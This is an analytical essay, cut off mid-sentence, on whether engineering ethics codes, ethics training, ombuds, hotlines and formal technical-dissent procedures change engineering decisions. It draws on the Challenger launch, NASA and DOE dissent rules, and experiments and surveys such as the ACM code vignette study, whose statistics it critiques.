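# Do ethics codes, ethics training, ombudsmen and open-door policies change engineering decisions?

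## The devices, and what it means to change an engineering decision

Engineers in companies and government agencies sometimes believe that a product is unsafe or that a colleague is breaking the rules, but often someone else has the power to act. Professional societies and employers have set up devices to help engineers in this position, from codes of ethics to confidential advisers to formal appeals. The codes are the oldest. The American Institute of Electrical Engineers adopted one in 1912, and by 1915 every major engineering organisation in the United States had its own, according to *Engineering Codes of Ethics* (Luegenbiehl and Davis, 1992), a teaching text. Formal appeals came later and tended to follow disasters. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up its procedure in 1980, a year after the Three Mile Island meltdown, and NASA widened its own after the loss of the space shuttle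 Columbia in 2003, according to *Stifling Dissent*, a report by the watchdog group POGO on dissent inside US agencies.

It is easy to show that an organisation has such devices, but much harder to show whether they change engineering decisions. An *engineering decision* here means a choice about design, testing, limits, release or operation that people with authority over the product make on technical grounds.

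### Codes and training

A *professional code* is a code of ethics that an engineering or computing society issues for its members or for the whole profession. The 1912 electrical engineers' code put the interest of the client or employer first, while modern codes put the public first. The *Code of Ethics for Engineers* of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) says members must hold public safety, health and welfare paramount. If someone overrules their judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property, they must notify the employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate".

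The society also has a Board of Ethical Review, which answers members' questions with opinions about their own duties. In one NSPE case, an engineer at a company with large defence contracts urged management to reject a subcontractor's plans because the engineer thought they would cause excessive cost and delay. Management refused, put a critical memorandum in the engineer's file and then imposed three months' probation. The Board concluded that the engineer had an ethical right to keep pressing, as a matter of personal conscience, but no ethical obligation to, since nobody alleged a danger to public health or safety. It added that engineers who keep pressing may lose their jobs. It did not judge whether the plans were adequate or whether the probation was fair.

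Engineering societies rarely enforce their codes, as Luegenbiehl and Davis point out. An engineer who breaks one is unlikely to be expelled or even formally censured, and most engineers have no licence to lose.

A *corporate code*, a company's written rules of conduct for its staff, has more force, because the company can discipline or dismiss people who break it. Many American firms must have one. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for US government purchasing, includes a contract clause, FAR's *Contractor Code of Business Ethics and Conduct* (2021), that requires a contractor to have a written code within 30 days of winning the contract and to make a copy available to every employee working on it. Within 90 days the contractor must also start ethics training and open an internal reporting line, though small businesses and suppliers of commercial products are exempt from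 both. The clause covers crime and "improper conduct" such as fraud, bribery and conflicts of interest, so it usually doesn't apply when a manager accepts a thinner safety margin than the engineers wanted.

*Ethics training* is teaching, by an employer or a university, about such rules and how to apply them. It takes up staff time and at best improves their judgement about what to do. Under the FAR clause, training covers the contractor's own standards and procedures. Luegenbiehl and Davis built their module around a real technical decision, the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Neither kind of training gives trainees any authority over a product.

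### Channels for a concern

The remaining devices are *concern channels*, internal routes by which staff can raise a concern. The simplest is the *open-door policy*, a standing promise that staff may take a concern to any manager, not only their own. *Differing Professional Opinions for Technical Issues* (2011), an order of the US Department of Energy, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons sites, comes close to such a policy. It encourages employees to report concerns to their supervisor or "to any level of management". An open-door policy promises only that the manager will listen, so the outcome depends on the manager. If that manager controls the test schedule, a conversation can change a decision the same day.

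An *ombudsman* (practitioners now usually say "ombuds") is a neutral, confidential person, inside an organisation or on retainer to it, who hears concerns and helps to resolve them but does not decide them. Both the existing and the proposed rules in the International Ombuds Association's *IOA Standards of Practice Revisions For Community January 2026* (2026) bar an ombudsman from making business or policy decisions, adjudicating, or conducting formal investigations. The association's own *IOA Ombuds Charter* (2022) adds that its ombuds has no authority to "make or override decisions". The association's *DRAFT Compendium Document* (2026) describes three ways a visit can go: the visitor acts, perhaps by speaking to a supervisor; the ombudsman steps in, for instance by raising a pattern of complaints with senior people; or the visitor files a formal report somewhere else. An ombudsman can therefore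 help a safety concern reach the people who can act on it, but has no say in what they decide. The ombudsman normally needs the visitor's permission to pass on anything that could identify them, except when there is an imminent risk of serious harm.

A *hotline* is a telephone or web line for reporting concerns, often anonymously; some companies call theirs an integrity line. The company is responsible for it, though an outside firm frequently supplies the system. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) uses data from one such supplier to analyse nearly two million reports from over 1,000 listed US companies. The reports covered matters such as accounting problems, harassment, theft of company property and workplace safety. Managers review each report, and an investigation or disciplinary action may follow. The people who handle reports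 can establish who did what, but they seldom have authority over a design.

A *technical dissent procedure* is a formal process that obliges an organisation to examine a technical disagreement and answer it in writing. It is the only one of these devices that ends in a ruling on the technical question itself. NASA's governance policy (NASA, 2023) gives a team member weighing a decision three choices: agree, disagree but fully support the decision, or disagree and raise a Formal Dissent. In a Formal Dissent, both sides write down the facts they agree on and their own positions, then present them together to the next level of management. The dissenter can appeal as far as the NASA Administrator, and any official who rejects the dissent must explain why.

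The Department of Energy's version is closer to a tribunal, and it is also open to employees of contractors and subcontractors. The engineer submits a written case and may propose experts for the review panel. The panel may not include anyone who has authority over the engineer or who helped to formulate the disputed requirement. A senior official makes the decision after receiving the panel's recommendation, and needs an under secretary's agreement to depart from it. Management still has the power to decide, but the dissenter gets a hearing from managers who did not make the original choice, and receives written reasons.

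NASA also has Technical Authorities, which are a stronger check than a concern channel. They are engineering, safety and medical officials whose funding does not come from the projects they oversee, and a project cannot accept a safety risk without their formal concurrence. They therefore take part in the decision itself rather than appealing against it, as a dissenter does.

### Two routes to a different decision

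Ethics codes and training are meant to change what engineers think is right, while ombudsmen and open-door policies are meant to carry their objections to someone who can act on them. The two kinds of device can fail for unrelated reasons.

The Challenger launch is the standard example of the judgement route. On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, unanimously recommended against launching the next morning. They feared the cold would stiffen the O-rings, the seals between booster segments. Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, agreed with them, and NASA would not launch without Thiokol's approval. Then Lund's boss asked him to think like a manager rather than an engineer. Lund changed his mind, the shuttle launched, and all seven astronauts aboard died.

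Luegenbiehl and Davis argue that a shared code exists for situations like this one. Without a code, an employer can treat a refusal as a personal scruple and find another engineer who doesn't share it. A code lets the engineer refuse *as an engineer* and expect the next engineer to refuse too. Luegenbiehl and Davis concede that the code would have no effect unless most engineers kept to it. They also searched the main American codes of the time for what Lund should have done, and found the wording surprisingly unhelpful, since it was not even clear whether astronauts counted as "the public".

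Lund needed no channel, because the Thiokol executive who was to sign the launch approval would do so only if Lund agreed. Most engineers are in the position of Lund's subordinates, who could object but could not stop the launch. For them the outcome depends on a chain of four steps:

1. The device covers the engineer, and the engineer knows of it.
2. The engineer uses it.
3. The concern gets to a person with authority over the decision.
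4. That person changes the decision.

Each step can be given a probability, on the condition that the steps before it have succeeded, and the product is the chance that a justified objection changes the outcome. Take some invented numbers. Suppose a channel covers and is familiar to 80% of engineers, 30% of those use it when they have a justified objection, half of the concerns they raise get to someone with authority, and that person changes course in one case out of five. Then

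0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.024,

or 24 changed decisions for every 1,000 justified objections. Of the 1,000, 800 come from engineers who know the channel, 240 go into it and 120 get to someone who could act. No single step in this example looks disastrous, yet 976 objections come to nothing.

The figure would be 48 if twice as many engineers were willing to use the channel, or if managers changed course in twice as large a share of cases. Telling every engineer about the channel would raise it only to 30, which is a reason not to expect much from posters and annual reminders where most staff already know. A device's *reach* is the share of staff who are covered by it, know of it and are willing to use it, here 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%. Reach can also differ between groups, as when a channel serves permanent staff well but misses contractors almost entirely.

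This calculation is too simple in two ways. It treats the steps as independent, but engineers stop raising concerns when they see that nothing comes of them, so a change in how managers respond would probably also change how many engineers use the channel. It also credits the channel with all 24 changed decisions, though some might have changed anyway after an informal conversation. If ten would have, the channel changed only 14.

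What should count as a changed decision is itself open to argument. Researchers on whistleblowing have used stricter and looser tests, which *Whistleblowing in financial practice*, a review of that literature, brings together. On the strict test a report is effective if the practice stops, at least partly because of the report, within a reasonable time. On a looser one it is enough that the organisation opens an investigation or amends a policy. For engineering decisions the strict test is the right one, and timing is a large part of it. The Department of Energy's standard schedule allows 80 working days, about sixteen weeks, between accepting a dissent and answering it. Lund had one evening. (Where there is imminent danger, the department's rules do send the information to line management at once, in parallel with the review.)

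### Misconduct and technical disagreement

*Misconduct* means breaking a rule, such as by falsifying a test record, taking a bribe or punishing a colleague for speaking up. In a *technical disagreement*, competent people look at the same evidence and judge a risk differently. An investigator can settle a misconduct case by finding out the facts and comparing them with the rule. In a technical disagreement the facts may not be in dispute, and the engineer needs somebody qualified to weigh them again.

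The night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers had to extrapolate because the company had done almost no testing below 40°F. Lund's boss reviewed the same data and concluded that the O-rings should hold. An investigator answering a hotline that night would have had trouble identifying a rule that anyone had broken.

Most of the devices are better suited to misconduct than to disagreements. The reporting line in the FAR clause is for "suspected instances of improper conduct". Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US agencies, look for waste, fraud, abuse and breaches of law, and POGO quotes the head of their council as saying that they "are not to settle policy disputes". Resolving a dispute takes different procedures, which POGO found mostly in agencies where the disagreements are technical. In other agencies, a dissent channel may only ensure that leaders hear the objection.

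Department of Energy rules separate technical dissent from allegations of fraud. Officials who receive a fraud allegation through the dissent procedure must pass it to the inspector general. They also do not accept anonymous submissions. This makes sense for a technical argument, which a panel has to be able to question, but it removes the anonymity that attracts frightened staff to hotlines.

Technical disagreement and misconduct can be hard to tell apart in practice. The engineer in the NSPE case believed that a subcontractor was failing to meet the specification, which sounds like a broken rule, but the specification was open to interpretation and management read it differently. A technical disagreement can also turn into misconduct, most obviously when a manager retaliates. *Retaliation* is harm to someone's job, pay, prospects or standing because they raised a concern.

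### Why the effect is hard to measure

Most technical disagreements never enter any record. In *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, a seminar for NASA engineers, Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023) described informal dissent as an everyday event that projects should handle themselves. They told Technical Authorities to seek out people who disagree and try to settle the matter before it becomes formal. The Department of Energy also wants issues resolved "at the lowest possible level", and its current web page for the procedure reserves formal filing for "rare cases". A count of formal dissents therefore includes only disagreements that ordinary argument failed to settle. A low count could mean that ordinary argument works well or that people are afraid, and POGO heard both explanations from the officials and employees it interviewed.

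It is also hard to tell when an objection has prevented an accident. Had Lund held firm, NASA would have postponed the launch, the shuttle might have flown safely on a warmer day, and nobody could have shown that the refusal saved seven lives. Some at Thiokol would no doubt have remembered it as an expensive delay. Researchers can therefore rarely be confident that they have identified a "justified objection", the starting point of the chain above. A rejected dissent is also not in itself a failure of the procedure, since the dissenter may have been wrong.

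The number of hotline reports is also hard to interpret. A rise may mean that a company has more trouble, or that its staff are readier to speak and its managers hear of trouble sooner. Stubben and Welch discuss both interpretations in a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018). They found that an increase of one standard deviation in hotline use was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4% less paid in settlements. This comparison across companies supports the second interpretation. But the heavy users were also older and more profitable firms, so the hotline may not be the cause, and fewer lawsuits do not show that any engineering design changed.

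Under the association's standards, ombudsmen keep no permanent records containing confidential information. This protects the people who consult them, but it also leaves outsiders without a case file they could use to trace a concern to a decision.

Codes do not even produce reports that can be counted. Luegenbiehl and Davis suppose that engineers generally act as their code requires "whether or not they know it exists". If so, engineers' good conduct is not evidence that the written code had any effect, because upbringing, schooling and the example of colleagues could have produced it. To isolate the document's effect, a researcher has to show it to some people and not others, and compare their decisions.

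## Experiments on codes of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society, updated its code of ethics in 2018 for the first time since 1992. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) compared the choices of people who had the new code in front of them with those of people who did not. It was a *vignette study*, in which people say what they would do in a briefly described situation.

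The participants were 63 students on a third-year software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. All imagined that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. A randomly assigned control group of 34 students and 56 professionals read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The other 29 students and 49 professionals read that the backbone was the ACM code, with a short version on the page and the full text one click away. The experiment measures only what a code adds to a general statement about ethics, since the control group also read one.

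Each participant then answered eleven vignettes in random order, choosing between two actions or "unsure". The team took most of them from posts that programmers had tagged "ethics" on a question-and-answer site, on themes such as user data, code quality and honesty to customers. Four came from an older study of business students. Two vignettes resembled recent scandals involving Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests and an engineer's removal of self-driving car code from Waymo. Apart from these two, the team preferred vignettes on which pilot participants had disagreed, reasoning that people don't need a code to make easy choices. Selecting for disagreement may also have favoured dilemmas that a code of broad principles doesn't settle.

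For each vignette, the team compared the two groups with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the answers and checks whether one group's ranks are higher on average. If the code had no effect and the tests were independent, eleven tests at the usual 5% level would still have a 43% chance (1 − 0.95¹¹) of producing at least one "significant" result. The team therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which compares the *k*th smallest p-value with *k* × 0.05/11. If only one p-value is small, it must be below about 0.0045 to count as significant.

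No vignette showed a significant difference among students or professionals. Excluding two students who had neither opened the full code nor spent thirty seconds on the background page did not change this. The widest gap among the professionals was on a vignette about intellectual property, where 35 of the 49 who had the code (71%) picked the first option, against 28 of 56 controls (50%). The published counts give that gap a p-value of about 0.02, which would have been significant in a study with one vignette. With eleven tests, chance alone produces at least one result that strong nearly a quarter of the time.

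### The emissions vignette

In the vignette modelled on Volkswagen, the developer in effect decides whether to write software that cheats a test. The paper's results table labels the two answers only A and B, but the student counts show that A means writing the software. McNamara and colleagues report that none of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would write it, so at most 44 students could have agreed to. Since 47 students chose B, B must mean refusing.

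| Participants | A (write the software) | Unsure | B | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals with the code | 21 | 1 | 27 | 42.9% |
| Professionals without it | 21 | 3 | 32 | 37.5% |
| Students with the code | 5 | 1 | 23 | 17.2% |
| Students without it | 7 | 3 | 24 | 20.6% |

The share of professionals willing to write the cheating software was 5.4 percentage points higher with the code than without it, a gap well within what chance produces. Among students and professionals together, 26 of 78 (33%) were willing with the code and 28 of 90 (31%) without it. Perhaps the most worrying result, which has nothing to do with the code, is that two in five experienced developers said they would write the software, about twice the rate among students.

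### How large an effect the experiment could have found

A null result is only informative if the experiment would probably have detected an effect worth caring about. The standard error of a difference between two proportions is

√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ).

An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level if the difference is about 2.8 standard errors. If 37.5% of developers would write the software without a code, as in the control group, and 14.5% would write it with one, the standard error for groups of 56 and 49 is 0.082. Multiplying that by 2.8 gives 0.23, the gap between the two rates. The code would therefore have had to dissuade about three in five of the willing developers for the experiment to detect its effect reliably. A rise from about 40% would have to be some 27 points, because proportions near one half vary most. These figures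 ignore the correction for multiple tests. An effect confined to one vignette would have had to be close to 30 points.

If the code had lowered the rate by ten points, the experiment would have had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting it. Detecting a drop of that size reliably would take about 340 people in each group.

The 95% confidence interval for the professionals' difference runs from a fall of 13 points to a rise of 24, so the data are compatible with a code that stops a third of the willing developers. Adding the students narrows the interval to between a 12-point fall and a 16-point rise. The code is therefore unlikely to have halved the rate of cheating, but it could have had an effect of five or ten points. An employer could reasonably think that worthwhile, since a code costs almost nothing to hand out.

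In some of the other vignettes, few participants chose the unethical option, so a code could not have improved the answers much. In the Waymo vignette, only 1 of 63 students and 11 of 105 professionals would have taken company data home on a personal drive.

McNamara and colleagues concede that a larger sample might have yielded significant results, and conclude only that they "found no evidence" of an influence. The press release from the researchers' university, NC State's *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers* (2018), makes a stronger claim in its title, although in the text Murphy-Hill says only that the team was unable to find an effect. The experiment then became a standard citation in writing about AI ethics, although it tested only 168 people's answers to hypothetical questions. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) describes it to answer whether guidelines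 change individual decisions, and *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) quotes its conclusion in a survey of ethics in software development.

### The students who knew about Volkswagen

After the vignettes, participants could say whether they had recognised any news stories. Of the 44 students who did not mention the Volkswagen scandal, 12 (27%) said they would write the cheating software, compared with none of those who did mention it, a statistically significant difference (p = .013). McNamara and colleagues suggest that well-known cases might influence developers more effectively than a code does.

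This is only a correlation, because the study did not randomly assign knowledge of the Volkswagen scandal. Students who follow news about engineering scandals may be more careful people. The order of the questions matters too, because a student who had just agreed to write the software had a reason not to mention that it resembled a notorious fraud. Students who knew the story also knew that the company was caught and paid billions, so they may have been responding to the penalty. Only one of the 105 professionals mentioned the scandal, so their answers can't show which explanation is right. A proper test would give a random half of the participants a short account of a past case before they all see a different dilemma.

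### Business students and managers

McNamara and colleagues (2018) modelled their experiment on *Can corporate codes of ethics influence behavior?* (Cleek and Leonard, 1998). Cleek and Leonard gave 150 business students a questionnaire with seven ethical scenarios and concluded that corporate codes do not influence ethical decisions. McNamara and colleagues improved on this design by using people who write software and by tracking whether the students among them opened the code of ethics. Of the earlier studies of simulated decisions that McNamara and colleagues cite, six found fewer unethical choices where there was a code, and two, including Cleek and Leonard's, found no significant effect.

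A much larger experiment found a positive effect. In early 2015 researchers invited 4,659 managers at a European multinational to take part, and 1,005 did. A random 95 received no code. The other 910 received one of ten versions of a one-page code for a fictitious company, followed by a short training exercise on it. All ten versions had the same rules but presented them differently, with pictures of good or bad conduct, an encouraging or a threatening foreword, examples, or tightly worded rules with or without the board's signatures. Two versions added a whistleblowing channel, run either by the compliance officer or by an outside lawyer.

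The managers then rated how likely they were to take the action described in each vignette, on a scale from 1 to 6. Four vignettes involved a temptation, such as accepting a business partner's VIP ticket to a Formula One race or charging the company for dinner with one's wife. Two involved reporting someone else, such as a boss who wanted a kickback from a supplier. Across the four temptations (total score 4 to 24), managers without a code averaged 7.6 and managers with one averaged 6.6. The difference is statistically significant, at about 0.3 of a standard deviation, but having a code explained less than 1% of the variation between managers. Managers with a code were also slightly more willing to report others, averaging 9.8 against 9.2 on a scale from 2 to 12.

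The right way to test whether a code's design matters is to compare the ten versions with one another, and they differ by no more than chance would predict (F = 0.97, p ≈ 0.47, calculated from the published means and standard deviations). The researchers concluded that design matters more than having a code at all, because some versions did significantly better than no code and others did not. This doesn't follow, because ten equally effective versions, each compared with the same 95 managers, would also produce some results just above the significance threshold and some just below it. A simpler reading is that any short code has a small effect on people who have just studied it.

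Naming a whistleblowing channel in the code made no reliable difference to managers' willingness to report. Managers whose code offered the outside lawyer were slightly more willing to report than those whose code offered the compliance officer, but the gap shrank once the researchers controlled for region, rank and other characteristics. Managers in research and development, probably the group closest to engineers, were about half a point less willing to report than managers in other functions. Managers who had attended more of the company's compliance training were more willing to report others but, with the same controls, no more likely to behave well themselves. The training was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the difference in willingness to report.

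Differences between the experiments may explain why the one with managers found an effect and the one with developers did not. The managers' control group had no code and no training exercise, so any reminder about rules could make a difference, whereas McNamara's controls had already read that their company cared about ethics. The managers' code was modelled on their employer's own, which had a specific rule for each temptation, while the ACM's sets out general principles for a whole profession. McNamara's sample of professionals was also small enough that the comparison would have missed an effect of 0.3 standard deviations about two times in three.

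### Experiments on what engineers build

The vignettes about dinners, racing tickets and cheating on an emissions test involve misconduct, and none poses a technical disagreement. Nobody appears to have repeated McNamara's experiment with engineers or AI developers since 2018. Two later experiments come closer to an engineering decision, but neither tests a code of ethics.

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, had about 400 machine-learning engineers write programs to predict people's mathematics scores from the kind of information on a job application. Most were on a university bootcamp, where the task was a graded assignment, and the rest were freelancers. The researchers could check the predictions against real test results. One group got training data that represented the population badly, a common source of bias. A second group got better data. The other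 two groups got the poor data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one of them also got a jargon-free paper on how to correct for the problem.

Better data reduced bias most. The reminder, which is the closest thing here to a code, made predictions more accurate, mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most of those given it did not follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had only the reminder. The gain among those who understood the paper is weaker evidence than the other results, because they were probably better engineers to begin with.

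In *Priming Engineers to Think About Sustainability*, Hu and Shealy (2022) gave 40 civil and environmental engineering students a real case from Seattle, where heavy rain was washing sewage into a creek. The students had to recommend either conventional storm drains or a "green" design with planted channels and permeable paving. Before considering cost and risk, a randomly chosen half read about another city's use of a sustainability rating system, then scored both options on five of its criteria, such as quality of life and water quality. Compared with the other half, these students saw greater benefits in the green design (p = .04) and were more likely to recommend it.

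This result suggests that ethical prompts work, but each group had only 20 students, and the exercise made it fairly plain which considerations the researchers cared about. The prompts may also have worked because Hu and Shealy made students apply particular criteria to two designs, whereas a code gives engineers a general duty and leaves them to notice when it applies. Organisations can have engineers apply particular criteria by adding a question to a design review. Cowgill's technical paper is a reason not to expect too much even of specific guidance, since engineers can ignore that too.

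### Davis's reply: a code as an agreement

These experiments all treat a code as information that a person reads and then uses or fails to use. Michael Davis, who wrote the Challenger teaching text with Heinz Luegenbiehl, has a different view of what a code is for, and his view is the main reply to McNamara's result. Luegenbiehl and Davis consider two common explanations of why professions have codes. One is that engineers were imitating doctors and lawyers, and the other is that professions adopt codes in return for the pay and prestige society grants them. Neither explains why engineers have cared so much about the details of their codes, or why the early codes had so many rules about how engineers should treat one another.

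Luegenbiehl and Davis instead see a code as a "contract between professionals". Engineers share an aim, roughly to make safe and useful things efficiently, and each of them comes under pressure to cut corners to save money. The code commits them all to resist that pressure. Engineers don't literally sign this contract, but they owe it to one another to keep it, because each of them benefits from the others' restraint when claiming to be an engineer.

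The contract helps an engineer in Lund's position only if the next engineer would refuse too. The answers to the emissions vignette give an idea of how much depends on that. Suppose that a manager can ask four other developers after the first one refuses, and that each would independently agree with a probability of 40%. The probability that all four also refuse, so that the software is stopped, is 0.6⁴, or 13%. If a code lowered the rate of agreement to 30%, that probability would rise only to 24%. At a rate of 5% it would be 81%, and an engineer could refuse with some confidence that it would matter. On Davis's account, a code therefore helps far more if it produces near-unanimity than if it persuades a few individuals.

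A vignette answered alone could hardly detect this. Participants had no colleagues, no job to lose and no manager waiting to ask someone else, so they risked nothing by refusing and needed no one's support. The code group did read that the code was the backbone of their new company's culture, which hinted at a shared commitment, but they had no occasion to rely on it. A deeper problem is that both groups came from the same occupation. If shared professional standards already influence how developers behave, they influence the control group too, and comparing the two groups can't show that influence. McNamara and colleagues measured the effect of having the code at hand while answering a questionnaire. Working in a profession that has long had a code could have a large effect even if the effect they measured is zero.

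So the null result is only weak evidence against Davis's theory. The same data are stronger evidence against the ACM's code working as such an agreement. An agreement needs most engineers to keep to it, and two in five of the professionals were prepared to write software to cheat a test, so a developer who refused could not have counted on the next one to refuse too. The *ACM Code of Ethics* resembles Davis's contract in that it asks computing professionals to uphold its principles and to treat violations as inconsistent with ACM membership. But 88 of the 168 participants were not familiar with the ACM, and only 63 knew that it had a code.

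Newer engineers may be no better informed. In *Embedding ethics up front in AI and robotics*, Oostveen and Eimontaite (2026) surveyed 98 master's students in robotics and applied AI at a British university and found limited familiarity with professional codes. They also cite Stappenbelt's finding that students often think their own ethical standards are higher than their peers'. This belief is a problem for Davis's argument, because an engineer who holds it will expect the next person to say yes, whatever the code requires.

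*Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) raises the more basic objection that codes fail to guide software engineers in uncertain situations, which is when they need guidance. Davis can accept part of this. An agreement to put safety first could strengthen an engineer's refusal even if its wording left hard cases open, provided engineers agreed about the clear ones. It would not help where they disagree about whether a product is safe, since each side could claim to be keeping the agreement.

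Davis's theory could become untestable if it is used to explain away every null result, but it does make a prediction. If a code is an agreement, people should refuse unsafe work more often when they know that others have committed to the code. If it is only a reminder, that knowledge should make no difference. To test this, researchers could put paid developers in groups and have a manager offer a bonus to anyone willing to ship an unsafe product, moving on to the next person after each refusal. In some groups, everyone would read the code privately. In others, everyone would also see the rest of the group commit to it. Since people in a group influence each other, the researchers would have to compare whole groups, and they would need far more than 168 participants.

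Evidence from workplaces, including Davis's interviews in companies and surveys of staff, bears more directly on his theory. One such survey, *Ethical codes of conduct and organizational context* (2001), linked corporate codes, but not professional ones, to less perceived wrongdoing. A cheaper first experiment would keep McNamara's vignettes and add one sentence stating how many of the company's other developers would refuse.

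## Surveys and reviews of corporate codes and ethics training

Surveys ask people about the companies they work for, whereas participants in vignette experiments have no job at stake. However, survey researchers cannot choose which companies have a code. *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (Kaptein and Schwartz, 2008) reviewed 79 studies of corporate codes, most of them surveys. Of these, 28 (35%) found that codes work, 13 found a weak benefit, 26 found no significant relationship and 11 had mixed results. The remaining study, by the Ethics Resource Center in 1994, found harm. Staff thought worse of conduct at their workplace if the company had only a code, but better of it if the company also had ethics training and an ethics office.

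A tally like this gives a classroom exercise the same weight as a survey of thousands, and it counts "no significant relationship" as a failure even if the study was too small to detect one. The sorting is also less certain than the percentages suggest. One study appears under three of the headings. A survey of a petrochemical company, one of the few done in a business with many engineers, is counted as a success, but the review's text cites it as concluding that codes are ineffective because they are vague.

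Kaptein and Schwartz blame the conflicting results partly on definitions. Some researchers define a code as a list of rules and others as a statement of values, and their measures of success range from less fraud to a better reputation. The data are also weak. About 83% of the studies took place in the United States, response rates were as low as 9.5%, and 61% of the studies relied on people's perceptions. Questionnaires gave more favorable results than other methods, especially when they asked managers about their own company's code. In one such survey, 91% were satisfied with it. Finally, Kaptein and Schwartz criticize the lack of theory. Most researchers recorded only whether a company had a code, without a model of how a code might affect what people do.

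Two surveys that appear to contradict each other illustrate the first two problems. Farrell and colleagues (2002) collected questionnaires from 545 employees and 25 managers at eight companies. They found no link between having a code and how consistently employees behaved, and attributed at least 60% of the variation in ethical behaviour to an environment the companies shared. Adams and colleagues (2001) asked 766 American workers about conduct where they worked, and the 465 whose employer had a code reported fewer violations than the 301 whose employer had none.

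These findings are compatible. Farrell's team measured consistency, and staff can be consistently dishonest. Their comparison also covered only eight companies, so only a very large effect would have been visible, however many people answered. Adams's team sampled people from far more employers, but those whose employers have codes probably differ in other ways too, such as working for larger firms. Neither survey shows what would have happened at the same company without its code.

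Only four of the 79 studies used more or less objective records of conduct. In one, Mathews (1987) compared US manufacturers' codes with the civil actions that four federal agencies brought against the companies between 1973 and 1980, and found a slight effect that was not statistically significant. Kaptein and Schwartz point out that this comparison can mislead, since a company may write a code because it expects legal trouble, and a company with a code may be an easier target for regulators. In another study, Schiphol Airport in Amsterdam recorded 25% less damage to its vehicles six months after it introduced a code. Other changes at the airport could also explain the drop, and six months may be too short for the novelty of the code to wear off.

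An older experiment in the review is closer to Lund's position at Thiokol. Ford and colleagues (1982) asked participants to imagine that their boss had made a calculation error that made a break-even project look very profitable. The boss wanted them to sign the wrong figures and destroy the correct ones. One group read that the company's code did not cover this situation, and the other read that the code granted amnesty to an employee who told the boss's superior the truth. The two groups' decisions differed by 3%.

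Kaptein and Schwartz object that this shows only that a manager has more influence than a code. But both groups had the same boss, so the difference between them is a fair measure of the code's effect, and it was tiny. The case was hypothetical, but an amnesty is about as much protection as a written code can promise.

### Codes and the managers behind them

In *From Symbolic to Substantive Documents*, Kaptein (2009) tried to separate the existence of a code from what a company does with it. He sent questionnaires to a panel of Americans who worked for organisations with more than 200 staff, and 2,390 of them (78%) replied. They rated how often in the past year they had seen, or known first-hand of, misconduct such as false promises to customers, sexual harassment or insider trading. Asking about other people's conduct gives respondents less reason to lie than asking about their own.

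Kaptein then added possible explanations one after another and noted how much of the variation in observed misconduct they accounted for together.

| Explanation added | Variation explained so far |
|---|---|
| Age, sex, location and rank of the respondent | 0.5% |
| Whether the organisation has a code | 2.4% |
| How often it communicates the code | 5.1% |
| How accessible, clear and useful staff find that communication | 16.0% |
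| How many issues the code covers | 17.7% |
| How well senior and local managers live up to the code | 30.9% |

The existence of a code explained about 2% of the variation in observed misconduct, and Kaptein concluded that a code on its own is no more than a symbolic document. That conclusion is harsher than the figure warrants, because explained variation is the square of a correlation and makes modest effects look negligible. The correlation here was −0.15. Since 71% of respondents reported a code, this implies that people with a code observed about a third of a standard deviation less misconduct than people without one. The experiment with managers at a European multinational found an effect of about the same size.

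The order in which Kaptein added the explanations also matters. In his figures, the number of issues in the code seems to contribute only 1.7 percentage points, but it would have contributed 10.5 if he had added it right after the code's existence. The explanations overlap so much that the table isn't a reliable ranking of them.

The managers' contribution is the most striking result and the hardest to interpret. Staff rated their managers on six statements, for example that they set reasonable goals, are approachable when someone has bad news, and would never authorise illegal conduct to meet a target. The questionnaire asked staff to answer with the code in mind, but the statements describe any good manager, and staff could agree with all six in a company that had no code. The ratings may also be a result of the misconduct rather than a cause. An employee who has just watched a manager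 approve a false promise to a customer will probably not agree that managers would never do such a thing. Kaptein thinks this explanation is unlikely.

Staff ratings of local managers had about twice the weight of their ratings of senior managers. This matters for engineers because their immediate manager usually also controls the schedule that a safety concern would upset. Where staff rated both levels of management poorly, nothing else about the code made a significant difference, though this group was smaller, so effects were harder to detect.

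Once the model included every explanatory variable, having a code was associated with slightly more observed misconduct. Kaptein suggests that a code may teach staff to recognise misconduct they would otherwise have overlooked. The result may also be an artefact. Kaptein writes that he excluded people without a code from the analyses of communication, content and management, but then everyone in those models would have had a code, and the association between having one and misconduct could not have been estimated. The published degrees of freedom imply about 2,195 respondents in every model, and only about 1,700 had a code, so people without one appear to have been included.

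A larger problem for nearly every survey of this kind is that well-managed firms are probably more likely to have codes. Suppose that codes have no effect, that half of all firms are well managed, and that 90% of the well-managed firms and 50% of the badly managed ones have a code. Suppose also that 10% of employees see misconduct in well-managed firms and 30% do in badly managed ones. A survey would then find that 17% of employees report misconduct in firms with a code and 27% in firms without one. The correlation between having a code and seeing misconduct would be −0.11, close to Kaptein's −0.15. Firms that adopt a code after a scandal would bias the comparison the other way, so surveys may exaggerate the effect of codes, but this isn't certain.

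Kaptein's survey, like most of the others, took place at a single point in time. A better design would follow the same firms from before they adopt a code until well afterwards, and compare them with firms that did not adopt one in that period. Kaptein and Schwartz counted only three studies that followed firms over time.

### What the pooled studies show

A meta-analysis improves on counting results for and against by converting each study into a common unit and giving more weight to the larger ones. For two groups the usual unit is

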